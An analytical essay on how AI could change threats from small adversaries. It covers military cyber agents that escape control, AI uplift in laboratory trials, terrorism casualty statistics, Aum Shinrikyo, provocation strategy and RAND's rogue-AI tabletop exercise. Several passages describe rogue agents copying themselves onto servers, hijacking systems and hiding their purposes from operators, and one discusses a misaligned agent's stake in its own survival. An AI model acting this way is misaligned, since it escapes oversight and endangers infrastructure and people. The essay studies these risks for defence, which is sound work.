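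In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states will build autonomous agents for attacking infrastructure because the threat of such attacks is useful for coercion. A government that loses control of an armed robot can wait for it to run out of fuel and ammunition, but software agents need neither and can copy themselves. The danger therefore arises if a state builds such a weapon and loses control of it, even if the AI is no cleverer than people. Dubber and Lazar acknowledged that there was no public evidence of a fully autonomous agent of this kind in use. They thought the hardest part to automate was deciding what to do once inside a system.

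Their scenario differs from the human cases because it would give a small adversary something it could not have made alone. However, it assumes that the escaped agent would keep finding machines to run on and systems to damage while several governments tried to stop it. It also assumes that infrastructure attacks are a strong means of coercion, which Russia's experience in Ukraine gives good reason to doubt.

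Other specialists think such warnings are exaggerated. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, the journalist Johnson (2026) reports a dispute over an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might assemble a network of hijacked computers capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the attack would work, how the network would last or how it would escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly a specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said that Anthropic's most capable models could not escape and run elsewhere because they need machines found only in data centres.

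Tait's point is strong for the largest models but weaker for open-weight ones. In Palisade Research's tests, a model small enough to run on a single data-centre processor installed working copies of itself on deliberately vulnerable servers. If such models reach today's best cyber skills in six or seven months, Tait's argument mostly shows that the threat is delayed. Martin's objection is harder to answer. The scenario requires an attacker to break into many computers and then keep control of them while their owners and governments respond, and there is still very little evidence on that second step.

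One week in September 2026 suggests that people currently threaten infrastructure more than AI agents do. As the news site Machine noted in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026), someone using simple means took German power stations offline just before researchers reported that thousands of AI agents had posted on a German wiki. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the agents weren't targeting the grid.

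### Whether AI loosens the trade-off

AI probably helps attackers most by saving them time. Russia's hackers took months to learn how an unfamiliar system worked, and much of that work is reading documents and writing software, which AI does quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got into only a few of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took days to gain administrator-level control of some of its machines.

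A shorter preparation also gives the defender less time to notice the intruder. Suppose an intruder has a 5 percent chance of discovery each month. The chance of staying hidden through 19 months of preparation is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 percent. If AI cuts the preparation to two months, the chance rises to 0.95², or about 90 percent. The attacker would then be both faster and less likely to lose access, a combination that Maschmeyer's theory predicts is rare.

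But a hurried intruder tends to be more noticeable, and defenders have AI too. If the monthly chance of discovery rose to 39 percent, the chance of staying hidden for two months would fall back to about 37 percent, erasing the advantage. No real figures exist for either side. The outcome depends on whether AI reduces preparation time faster than it improves detection, and that may differ between a well-staffed national grid and a small town's waterworks.

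AI is less certain to help attackers control equipment. In the spying campaign, the model's reports sometimes included passwords that did not work or described public information as secret. Such mistakes would matter more in an attack on machinery. The 2016 hackers failed because they had misunderstood the equipment. An AI agent can practise on a simulation, but it can't confirm that the simulation matches the real plant until it acts.

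Some adversaries may not need control. NotPetya hurt Russia because it had an oil company to protect, diplomats who had to answer for the damage, and officers whom a court could charge. A human group with no such interests, or a misaligned agent indifferent to bystanders, could accept wide and unpredictable damage that a state would try to avoid. Such an adversary would mainly have to trade speed against intensity, and AI could improve both. NotPetya therefore suggests that reckless adversaries are more dangerous than Maschmeyer's overall verdict implies, at least when they aim to disrupt. An uncontrolled attack is less useful for winning a concession, since a government can't end the attack by conceding if nobody is able to stop it.

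Cheap labour also allows more operations at once. Ten attacks, each causing an outage the size of the one in western Ukraine, would cut power for up to 13.5 million customer-hours and could strain repair crews that would cope with a single attack. They would also give investigators ten sets of evidence. The length of each outage would still depend on the crews, and AI can do little to lengthen repairs at a damaged site unless it also disrupts the repair work.

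The trade-off applies to outsiders, who must get into a system secretly before they can use it. It does not apply in the same way to an AI system that a utility has chosen to run part of its network, because that system already has access and understands the equipment. It can act at once, as the coding agent did when it caused Amazon's 13-hour outage. It would need to hide only its purposes, if it had any that its operators did not share.

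Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping ways to run essential services without computers. Ukraine had them in 2015, which is why the outage lasted only six hours. A utility that replaced its operators with an AI system and let their skills disappear would have no one to take over by hand if the system failed or caused the outage.

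## How deadly a small group's attack can be

Cutting off a city's electricity rarely kills many people, and most terrorist attacks don't either. But a few attacks have killed hundreds or thousands, and these account for a large part of the expected harm. To judge what a small adversary could do, we need to know how rare such attacks are and what has prevented more of them.

### The distribution of deaths

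*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) examines a database of attacks worldwide since 1968. The 9,101 deadly attacks in it killed an average of 4.35 people each. The deadliest, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people. The database counts the same day's attacks in Washington and Pennsylvania separately.

Above a certain size, the attacks follow a regular pattern called a power law. The chance that an attack kills at least x people is

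P(at least x deaths) = (x / m)^−(α − 1)

where m is the number of deaths at which the pattern begins and α sets how quickly larger attacks become rarer. Later work on an updated database of 13,274 deadly attacks estimated m at 10 and α at 2.4. The exponent is then −1.4. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer, wherever on the curve one starts.

The updated database has 994 attacks that killed ten or more people. If they followed this curve exactly, they would be distributed like this:

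| Deaths, at least | Share of these attacks | Expected number out of 994 | Share of all deaths in these attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 994 | 100% |
| 100 | 4% | 40 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 1.6 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.06 | 6% |

When deaths follow a power law, the average is a poor guide to the worst case. People's heights, by contrast, stay close to their average. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

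The New York attack was one of 9,101 deadly attacks in the 2007 study, but it accounts for about 83 percent of the variance, a standard measure of how widely figures spread around their average. Leaving it out lowers the average only from 4.35 to 4.05 deaths, but lowers the standard deviation from about 32 to 13. Collecting more data doesn't produce a stable estimate of the variance, because a power law with α between 2 and 3 has a finite average but an infinite variance.

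The same curve is compatible with very different worst cases. If α is 2.4, attacks that kill at least ten people would kill 35 on average. The deadliest of 994 such attacks would have an even chance of killing more than about 1,800 people. It would have a 5 percent chance of killing more than about 12,000 and a 1 percent chance of more than 37,000, according to Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*.

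The pattern holds across weapon types and countries' levels of economic development, although α varies. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) notes that it does not hold within individual regions or for individual tactics. The smooth worldwide curve may therefore be a mixture of several quite different ones, which would make it a weaker guide to any particular country or group.

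### The chance of another 11 September

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the New York attack was, given all the others. They removed it from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks and fitted a curve to each sample. They then calculated the chance that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would have been that deadly.

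A shorter calculation gives almost the same answer. With α at 2.4, an attack that kills at least ten people has a chance of (2,749 / 10)^−1.4, or about 0.000385, of killing at least 2,749. The chance that at least one of 994 attacks does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000385)^994 ≈ 32%

Clauset and Woodard's estimate was 30 percent when they fixed the threshold at ten deaths, and 35 percent when they estimated the threshold from each sample. Two other curves that fitted the data about as well gave 19 and 11 percent. They reported a range of 11 to 35 percent and concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier. That range covers only their central estimates, and the 90 percent interval for the 35 percent figure runs from 18 to 67 percent.

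Economically developed countries, which are most like the capable states considered here, suffered only 5.3 percent of the deadly attacks. The estimated chance that one of them would suffer an attack this size was about 22 percent, but the interval ran from 4 to 50 percent, which is too wide to be very useful.

The forecast for 2012–2021 depended mostly on how many deadly attacks there would be each year. The probability was 4 to 12 percent with 400 attacks a year, 19 to 46 percent with 2,000 and 64 to 94 percent with 10,000. No attack that deadly took place in those years, which is evidence against only the highest of these forecasts.

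Mohler, one of several statisticians who replied in the same journal, looked at bombings, for which Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37 percent chance of an attack this size. The single curve fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings badly. When he used a separate, steeper curve for those that killed more than 80 people, the chance fell to about 4 percent. He had chosen 80 by eye, and he acknowledged that 43 bombings might be too few to fit a curve to. Still, an estimate that can fall by a factor of nine after a reasonable change of method isn't a firm basis for planning.

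Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Its 90 percent intervals should contain that answer 90 percent of the time, but in two of six tests they contained it only 64 and 71 percent of the time. Gill (2013) doubted that 40 years of terrorism could be treated as one stable process, and pointed out that the data leave out attacks that groups cancelled or governments prevented.

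White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to illustrate how badly past rates can predict rare human acts. In 1864, a forecaster relying on the record would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three. In 1902, a forecaster relying on the previous 40 years would have expected about five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

The curve also doesn't account for weapons, so it can overstate or understate the danger. It gives a knife attack some chance of killing 10,000 people, which is physically absurd. Clauset and Woodard found that chemical and biological attacks had been rare at every size, so the curve can't be used to estimate how many people a contagious disease might kill.

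The curve also doesn't show who could carry out the deadliest attacks. Al-Qaeda had a sanctuary in Afghanistan when it planned the September 11 attacks. Two of the deadliest attacks since then were the Islamic State's massacre of more than 1,000 captured Iraqi recruits near Tikrit in 2014 and Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Both groups governed territory at the time. A small group without territory might not be able to carry out the deadliest attacks on the curve.

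### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had far more money and scientific talent than most groups that have wanted to kill on a large scale. A 1995 US Senate investigation estimated its assets at more than $1 billion, though other estimates are much lower. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and over a thousand had given up their jobs and property to live in its communes. Its members included numerous scientists and engineers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the American think tank CSIS.

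The movement's leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. After all 25 of its candidates lost in Japan's 1990 general election, the leadership began trying to cause mass death. It tried several times to spread biological agents but, as far as anyone knows, made nobody ill. A chemical attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people, and another on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14, counting victims who died years later. Thousands more needed medical treatment. Police raided the movement's premises two days after the Tokyo attack and arrested Asahara in May.

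The Oklahoma City bombing a month later killed 168 people, 12 times as many as the Tokyo attack. Two men did most of the work, with a tiny fraction of Aum's money.

The most detailed study of why Aum achieved so little is a 2011 report by Richard Danzig and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, based partly on interviews with imprisoned members. One obstacle was a lack of practical skill. Aum's specialists had university training, but training in a science doesn't guarantee that someone can make a procedure work. Researchers call this skill *tacit knowledge*, which people gain by doing something and find hard to write down.

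Secrecy made this problem worse. Only a small inner circle could know about the weapons, so Aum couldn't hire the best people or ask outsiders why something had failed. Fear of the police also disrupted the weapons program. When a newspaper reported in January 1995 that investigators had found suspicious traces near one of Aum's compounds, the leaders ordered evidence destroyed. They carried out the Tokyo attack in a hurry because they expected a raid.

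Aum was also badly managed. Asahara gave important jobs to people he trusted, whether or not they were the most capable, and funded projects according to his own enthusiasms. A strict hierarchy let him start an expensive programme without persuading anyone, but it also meant few people could tell him it was failing. The covert groups Shapiro describes had trouble controlling their members from a distance, whereas Aum's leaders misjudged what their members could do despite living alongside them.

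Danzig and colleagues did not find this record reassuring. Aum kept going after repeated failures and accidents, and Danzig and colleagues judged its chemical programme more capable than one would guess from the Tokyo death toll. They compared groups like Aum to people playing Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. Aum is also a single case, and it became famous because it partly succeeded.

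### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

AI could matter most to the first of Aum's problems, the lack of practical skill. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But such tests don't show whether an untrained person can apply the model's answers in the lab.

Trials done entirely on computers have found a large benefit from AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, so they were usually wrong even with help.

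The main laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks chosen to represent skills that could be misused. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

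Four people with AI completed the core series of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). Participants with AI tended to get further before they failed, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small hindrance to a large benefit.

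So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference between the groups. The researchers had expected 19 percent to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a real group, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But the participants had only eight weeks and a few hours of training in using AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

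A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), changes how we should interpret the result. It examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on one task that began with a planning step done entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 participants with AI as having passed this step, and 12 of them (21 percent) then succeeded in the laboratory. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 had a workable plan. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the practical part was 41 percent.

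The models had often given bad advice, so a lack of manual skill was not the only thing holding people back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. But the 29 may have been more able than the rest to begin with. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with the newer models, so the modest benefit measured in this trial came from AI that is already well out of date.

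*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several smaller trials, with mixed results. A 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 people found at most a mild benefit, and an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people found none. In another Anthropic trial, participants did 2.53 times as well with one model and 1.70 times as well with another.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a test in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan, half of them using the new Beam model and half using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. The report concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but 20 people are too few to settle this, and the test had no comparison group working without AI.

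Even if a trial found that AI helped a lot, risk would not rise in proportion. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate how much AI helps outside them.

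### Planning and conventional attacks

A person who plans an attack alone is hard to detect but has nobody to learn from. Joining a group provides advice but adds the risk of informers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI weakens this trade-off by combining the adaptable guidance of a human adviser with the secrecy of working alone, so they expect more attempts and more successes. They are moderately confident because people have used AI in documented plots, but the size of the effect with more capable AI agents is still a forecast.

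Kempkey and colleagues also think people learn things in war zones that they can't learn from openly available AI, such as how to use a weapon when someone is trying to stop them. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. They write that so far it is human skill that has spread between conflicts in this way.

Several writers think AI is most likely to make a difference in attacks with ordinary weapons. CSIS says that guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Terrorist groups stick with these weapons because they work, and because a failed experiment can expose the whole group. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent but not to produce many highly sophisticated attacks, because AI can't remove stress, inexperience or poor logistics. It cites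 a 2025 bombing in Delhi, where investigators reportedly found that an accused man had consulted ChatGPT and YouTube about making a weapon.

Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece from September 2026, argues that AI companies have focused too much on weapons of mass destruction. It compares the 168 deaths in the Oklahoma City bombing with five, by its count, in the Boston Marathon bombing, and the 130 deaths in the 2015 Paris attacks with 14 in San Bernardino that year. It attributes these differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

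The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. When deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, it is easy to find two attacks of the same general type with very different death tolls, and luck may explain part of the gap. The Paris attackers also had the backing of an organisation that held territory in Syria and Iraq. But the piece is right that competence matters, and even a small gain in competence across thousands of attacks could lead to many more deaths.

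Conventional attacks can be more likely than mass-casualty attacks but cause fewer expected deaths. Suppose conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI raises this by 10 percent, or 800 deaths. If AI also added a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, that would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. In a case like this, an AI company could reasonably give most of its attention to the rarer danger, but that wouldn't justify ignoring the common one. According to CSIS, mass-casualty weapons appeal most to cults and to people who want destruction for its own sake, neither of whom have supporters to lose.

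### Which of Aum's obstacles would remain

AI would probably help a human group like Aum most with the problems caused by secrecy. Aum's specialists couldn't show a failed experiment to an outside expert, but a similar group today could ask a model instead. A company that runs a model can refuse to answer and can report what it sees, but no company monitors the use of an open-weight model.

How much AI would help with practical skill is disputed. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is weak protection, drawing on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial of 153 novices gives the opposite view some support, since about 94 percent of them failed even with a laboratory provided. However, the novices worked alone for eight weeks, while Aum had trained staff and several years. If AI removed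 a few persistent errors, it could help a group like Aum more than the novices' results suggest.

AI would do less for a group whose leader promotes people for their loyalty and doesn't want bad news. It might offer an honest second opinion, but Asahara would have had to ask for one and believe it. A model inclined to agree with its user could make his misjudgements worse.

Most of the physical work would remain. Someone would still have to obtain materials and premises, handle dangerous substances without an accident and carry out the attack, and each step can attract attention. Automation is beginning to reduce the skill required for some laboratory work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and run experiments from requests in ordinary language. People still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies,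 and repaired its equipment.

These physical obstacles are greater for a misaligned AI agent than they were for Aum, because the agent would have to rely on proxies or machines. Aum had hundreds of believers who lived together, had handed over their savings and were willing to kill for their leader, but it still fell far short of its aims. Strangers an agent recruited online would be far less committed.

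If the agent wanted to keep running, it would also have a reason for restraint that Aum's leaders, who expected the world to end, lacked. It would depend on the people who maintain power stations, networks and data centres, so an attack deadly enough to stop their work would threaten the agent too, at least until machines could do that work without people. This dependence gives no protection against an agent that doesn't value its own survival, or against people who use AI to kill and don't care what happens afterwards.

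## Provoking the state into harming itself

The harm that follows an attack also depends on how the state responds. A government can do far more than any small group to disrupt its own economy, kill people abroad or start a war. Some groups have tried to make governments do these things.

### Five strategies of terrorism

*The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) treats terrorist violence as *costly signalling*. Anyone can make a threat, so others have little reason to believe a weak group's words. An attack is harder to fake, and it shows what the group can do and what it is willing to risk. The paper describes five strategies, which differ in whom the group wants to convince and of what.

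- **Attrition** is an attempt to convince a government that keeping a policy will cost more than giving it up.
- **Intimidation** is meant to convince a population that the group can punish disobedience and that the government can't protect people.
- **Provocation** goads a government into violence against ordinary people, so that they turn against it and towards the group.
- **Spoiling** wrecks peace talks by convincing the enemy that moderates on the group's side cannot or will not stop the violence.
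- **Outbidding** wins supporters away from rival groups by showing a greater will to fight.

One attack can serve several strategies. Kydd and Walter think the attacks of 11 September 2001 were probably both attrition and provocation. *Do the Means Match the Ends?* explains that attrition seeks a better bargaining position with the state, while provocation seeks a better military position. The combination is awkward because a group pursuing attrition hopes the government will give way, while one pursuing provocation hopes it will hit back hard.

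### How provocation works

Provocation has four steps. A small group attacks the state. The government retaliates broadly and harms people who had no part in the attack. Those people, and others who identify with them, come to see the government as their enemy. Some of them then join the group or give it money or shelter, which leaves it stronger than before.

The group needs this help because it usually hates the government far more than the people it claims to represent do. Kydd and Walter write that the Spanish government responded for years to attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA with repressive measures against the whole Basque community. Many Basques who did not condone the attacks turned against the government.

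The third step is a change of belief, and some invented numbers show what it depends on. Suppose people in a region think there is a 20 percent chance that the government is hostile to them. A hostile government would answer an attack with broad violence 80 percent of the time, and a well-meaning one only 20 percent of the time. After they see broad violence, the chance that the government is hostile becomes

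(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

Now suppose people believe the government cannot respond more precisely, so even a well-meaning one would respond broadly 80 percent of the time. They then learn nothing about its intentions from the violence, and the chance stays at 20 percent. Kydd and Walter take this argument from Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson, who showed that a government reveals indifference to its citizens when it could have responded precisely and chose not to. A capable state may therefore lose more goodwill than a weak one when it retaliates broadly, because people know it had other options.

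According to Kydd and Walter, provocation works only against governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the group's supporters, and one that strictly respects human rights can't be provoked. They think democracies are especially vulnerable because voters want to see action but can't see the most precise measures, such as infiltrating a cell or sharing intelligence. A broad response can also be reasonable if it eliminates the group's leaders, even though it angers some moderates.

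Only the last two steps need a population that can change sides. The state does the damage in the second step, so an adversary with no possible supporters could still cause that damage, although the adversary would not grow stronger as a result.

Kydd and Walter support their theory with well-chosen examples rather than a count of how often provocation succeeds. They also start from the claim that terrorism often works, which Abrahms's work on concessions contradicts. A harsh response also does not prove that a group wanted one, because a government may hit back at a group that expected it to give in. This is true even if violent groups are strategic actors, as political scientists and policymakers widely believe (Carter 2012, *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*).

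### The cost of responding to 11 September

The 11 September attacks cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (Roth, Greenburg and Wille), a staff study for the 9/11 Commission. Estimates of US spending in response vary with what they include.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda's spending on the attacks | $0.4–0.5 million |
| Al-Qaeda's budget for one year | about $30 million |
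| Extra American domestic security and related losses, 2001–2011 | $1.1 trillion |
| American wars, domestic counterterrorism and interest on war debt, spent or requested by 2021 | $5.8 trillion |
| The same with future obligations, mostly veterans' care | more than $8 trillion |

The domestic figure comes from *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011). It leaves out the wars but includes $417 billion of indirect losses, such as the time passengers spent in airport queues. The $5.8 trillion comes from *The U.S. Budgetary Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (Crawford, 2021). The highest figure comes from *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026), an overview by Costs of War, the Brown University research project that Crawford co-founded. The American figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

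By the highest estimate, the United States committed between $16 million and $20 million for every dollar al-Qaeda spent on the plot. Dividing by al-Qaeda's annual budget instead gives a ratio of about 270,000 to one. This comparison is fairer because the plot also depended on al-Qaeda's training camps and its refuge in Afghanistan, and support for the Taliban alone cost al-Qaeda about $20 million a year.

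The response also killed far more people than the attacks, which killed nearly 3,000. Costs of War estimates that violence in the wars that followed had killed between 905,000 and 940,000 people by 2023, at least 408,000 of them civilians. It puts indirect deaths, from causes such as disease and malnutrition, at 3.6 to 3.8 million, but that estimate is much less certain. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate of 2,300 additional road deaths in the United States by the end of 2003, because people drove to avoid flying and the new airport checks.

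It is debatable how much of this al-Qaeda caused. The war in Iraq accounts for a large part of the money and many of the deaths, and Kydd and Walter point out that the Bush administration already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein before the attacks. Some of the domestic spending also bought protection, though Mueller and Stewart doubt that it was worth the price. Using assumptions deliberately biased in favour of the spending, they estimate that it would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year, each doing $100 million of damage, to justify its cost.

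The ratio also comes from the most extreme case on record. Most terrorist attacks, including most deadly ones, lead to a police investigation and perhaps a trial. Anyone who multiplies the cost of a planned attack by 16 million to predict its damage assumes that the state will respond as the United States did in 2001.

### Harm without success

A high ratio means that the state suffered, but not that the attacker got what it wanted. *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success* (Lahoud, 2021) describes al-Qaeda's mission as undermining the world order of nation-states. Its more immediate aim was to make the United States leave the Middle East. The United States did withdraw its combat troops from Saudi Arabia in 2003, as al-Qaeda had demanded, but by then it had occupied Iraq with a far larger force.

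According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), Lahoud's study of documents that American forces captured when they killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 shows that he had expected the September 11 attacks to be a "decisive blow" after which Washington would withdraw from the region. In a 2004 video, however, he boasted that al-Qaeda had found it easy to provoke the Bush administration and was bleeding America towards bankruptcy. Kydd and Walter took the boast as a sign that al-Qaeda had understood its opponent. If Lahoud's findings are right, bin Laden had planned on attrition and, three years after the attacks, presented the result as successful provocation.

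The war badly damaged al-Qaeda. A commander told bin Laden of the group's "weakness, failure, and aimlessness" in a letter that Lahoud read to CBS News for its report *Exposing al Qaeda's Secrets*. The war also did not bankrupt the United States. Even $8 trillion is only about 2 percent of what the American economy produced over those two decades.

In 2006, however, the strategy seemed to be working. Kydd and Walter cited surveys showing that trust in the United States had fallen, and a report that the invasion of Iraq had helped al-Qaeda recruit and raise money. The invasion also gave al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch a war to fight. Provocation did bring in recruits, but al-Qaeda's leaders could not keep control of the movement those recruits joined. The Iraqi branch later became the Islamic State, which broke with al-Qaeda and competed with it.

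Al-Qaeda wanted specific political changes, and the money spent responding to it did not bring them about. The cost of the response is a better measure of success for an adversary that only wants to do harm or to keep a government busy elsewhere.

### Blaming the wrong party

A state can also harm itself by retaliating against someone who wasn't responsible. This mistake is easier to make after a cyberattack, because the attacker may be far away and can leave clues that point to somebody else.

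On 9 February 2018, a cyberattack disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Analysts at first disagreed about who was responsible, and some pointed to North Korea or China. Within about a month, researchers at the security company Kaspersky had concluded that someone had forged the evidence against North Korea. By then, journalists had reported that American intelligence agencies suspected Russia. The United States did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over the attack until October 2020.

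In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and claimed to act for the Islamic State. Islamist gunmen had killed 12 people at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier, so the claim was easy to believe, and prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. By June, investigators suspected Russian hackers instead.

Neither mistake led to a publicly known attack on the wrong party, and neither incident killed anyone. Governments could afford to wait for better evidence. A simple rule shows how pressure changes that. Let p be the chance that the main suspect is guilty, B the benefit of punishing the right party, C the cost of punishing the wrong one, and W the expected cost of waiting for better evidence. Retaliating now is better than waiting if

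p × B − (1 − p) × C > −W

Suppose punishing the wrong party is 20 times as bad as punishing the right one is good, so B is 1 and C is 20. If waiting does no harm, the government should be more than 95 percent sure before it acts. If it expects further attacks and puts the harm from waiting, W, at 5, the threshold falls to 71 percent. At that level of certainty, nearly three in ten retaliations would hit the wrong party. A frightened government may also overestimate W, or be surer of its suspect's guilt than the evidence justifies.

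It also matters which suspects investigators consider. Hugging Face did not at first know who had broken into its systems in July 2026. If investigators had considered only criminals and foreign states, they would have treated every clue as evidence for one or the other.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

The American research organisation RAND tested how officials might handle this uncertainty when AI agents are among the suspects. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion in which participants respond to an invented crisis, called Robot Insurgency.

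RAND held the four runs over two months starting in spring 2025, with different people each time. The format calls for 10 to 16 participants, lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They represented the interests of their assigned office but did not have to imitate a real officeholder. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and led the discussion.

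| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The exercise has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss who did it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

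The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking control of factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate. The participants reconsider their earlier advice and recommend what to do next.

In every run, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected.

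| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The United States can't mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely on shutting down networks. A wrong guess in the first turn could therefore waste a week and alienate the government whose help matters most in the second turn.

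The participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was guilty. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Because they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they were also more willing to take risks, and favoured more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

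Some of those measures could have done serious harm themselves. In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down vulnerable systems, but they doubted that the government could do this selectively and did not know how it would affect the economy. In the second turn, they also wanted ways to strike back at the agents, including extreme ones. In two runs, they discussed the public's reaction and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some thought a threat on that scale might warrant it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

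Smith and colleagues report that the participants wished they had faster ways to analyse AI systems and trace attacks, backups for essential services, and a response plan written in advance. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, which they worried would happen. In all four runs, participants said it would help to have a private channel to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis.

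A tabletop exercise is good at revealing what decision-makers would want to know and where their plans conflict. The conflict over China is the firmest result here because it follows from the options themselves, whoever is playing. The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, how often a real government would blame the wrong party, or whether any of the proposed responses would work. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but in RAND's scenario the agents were already everywhere.

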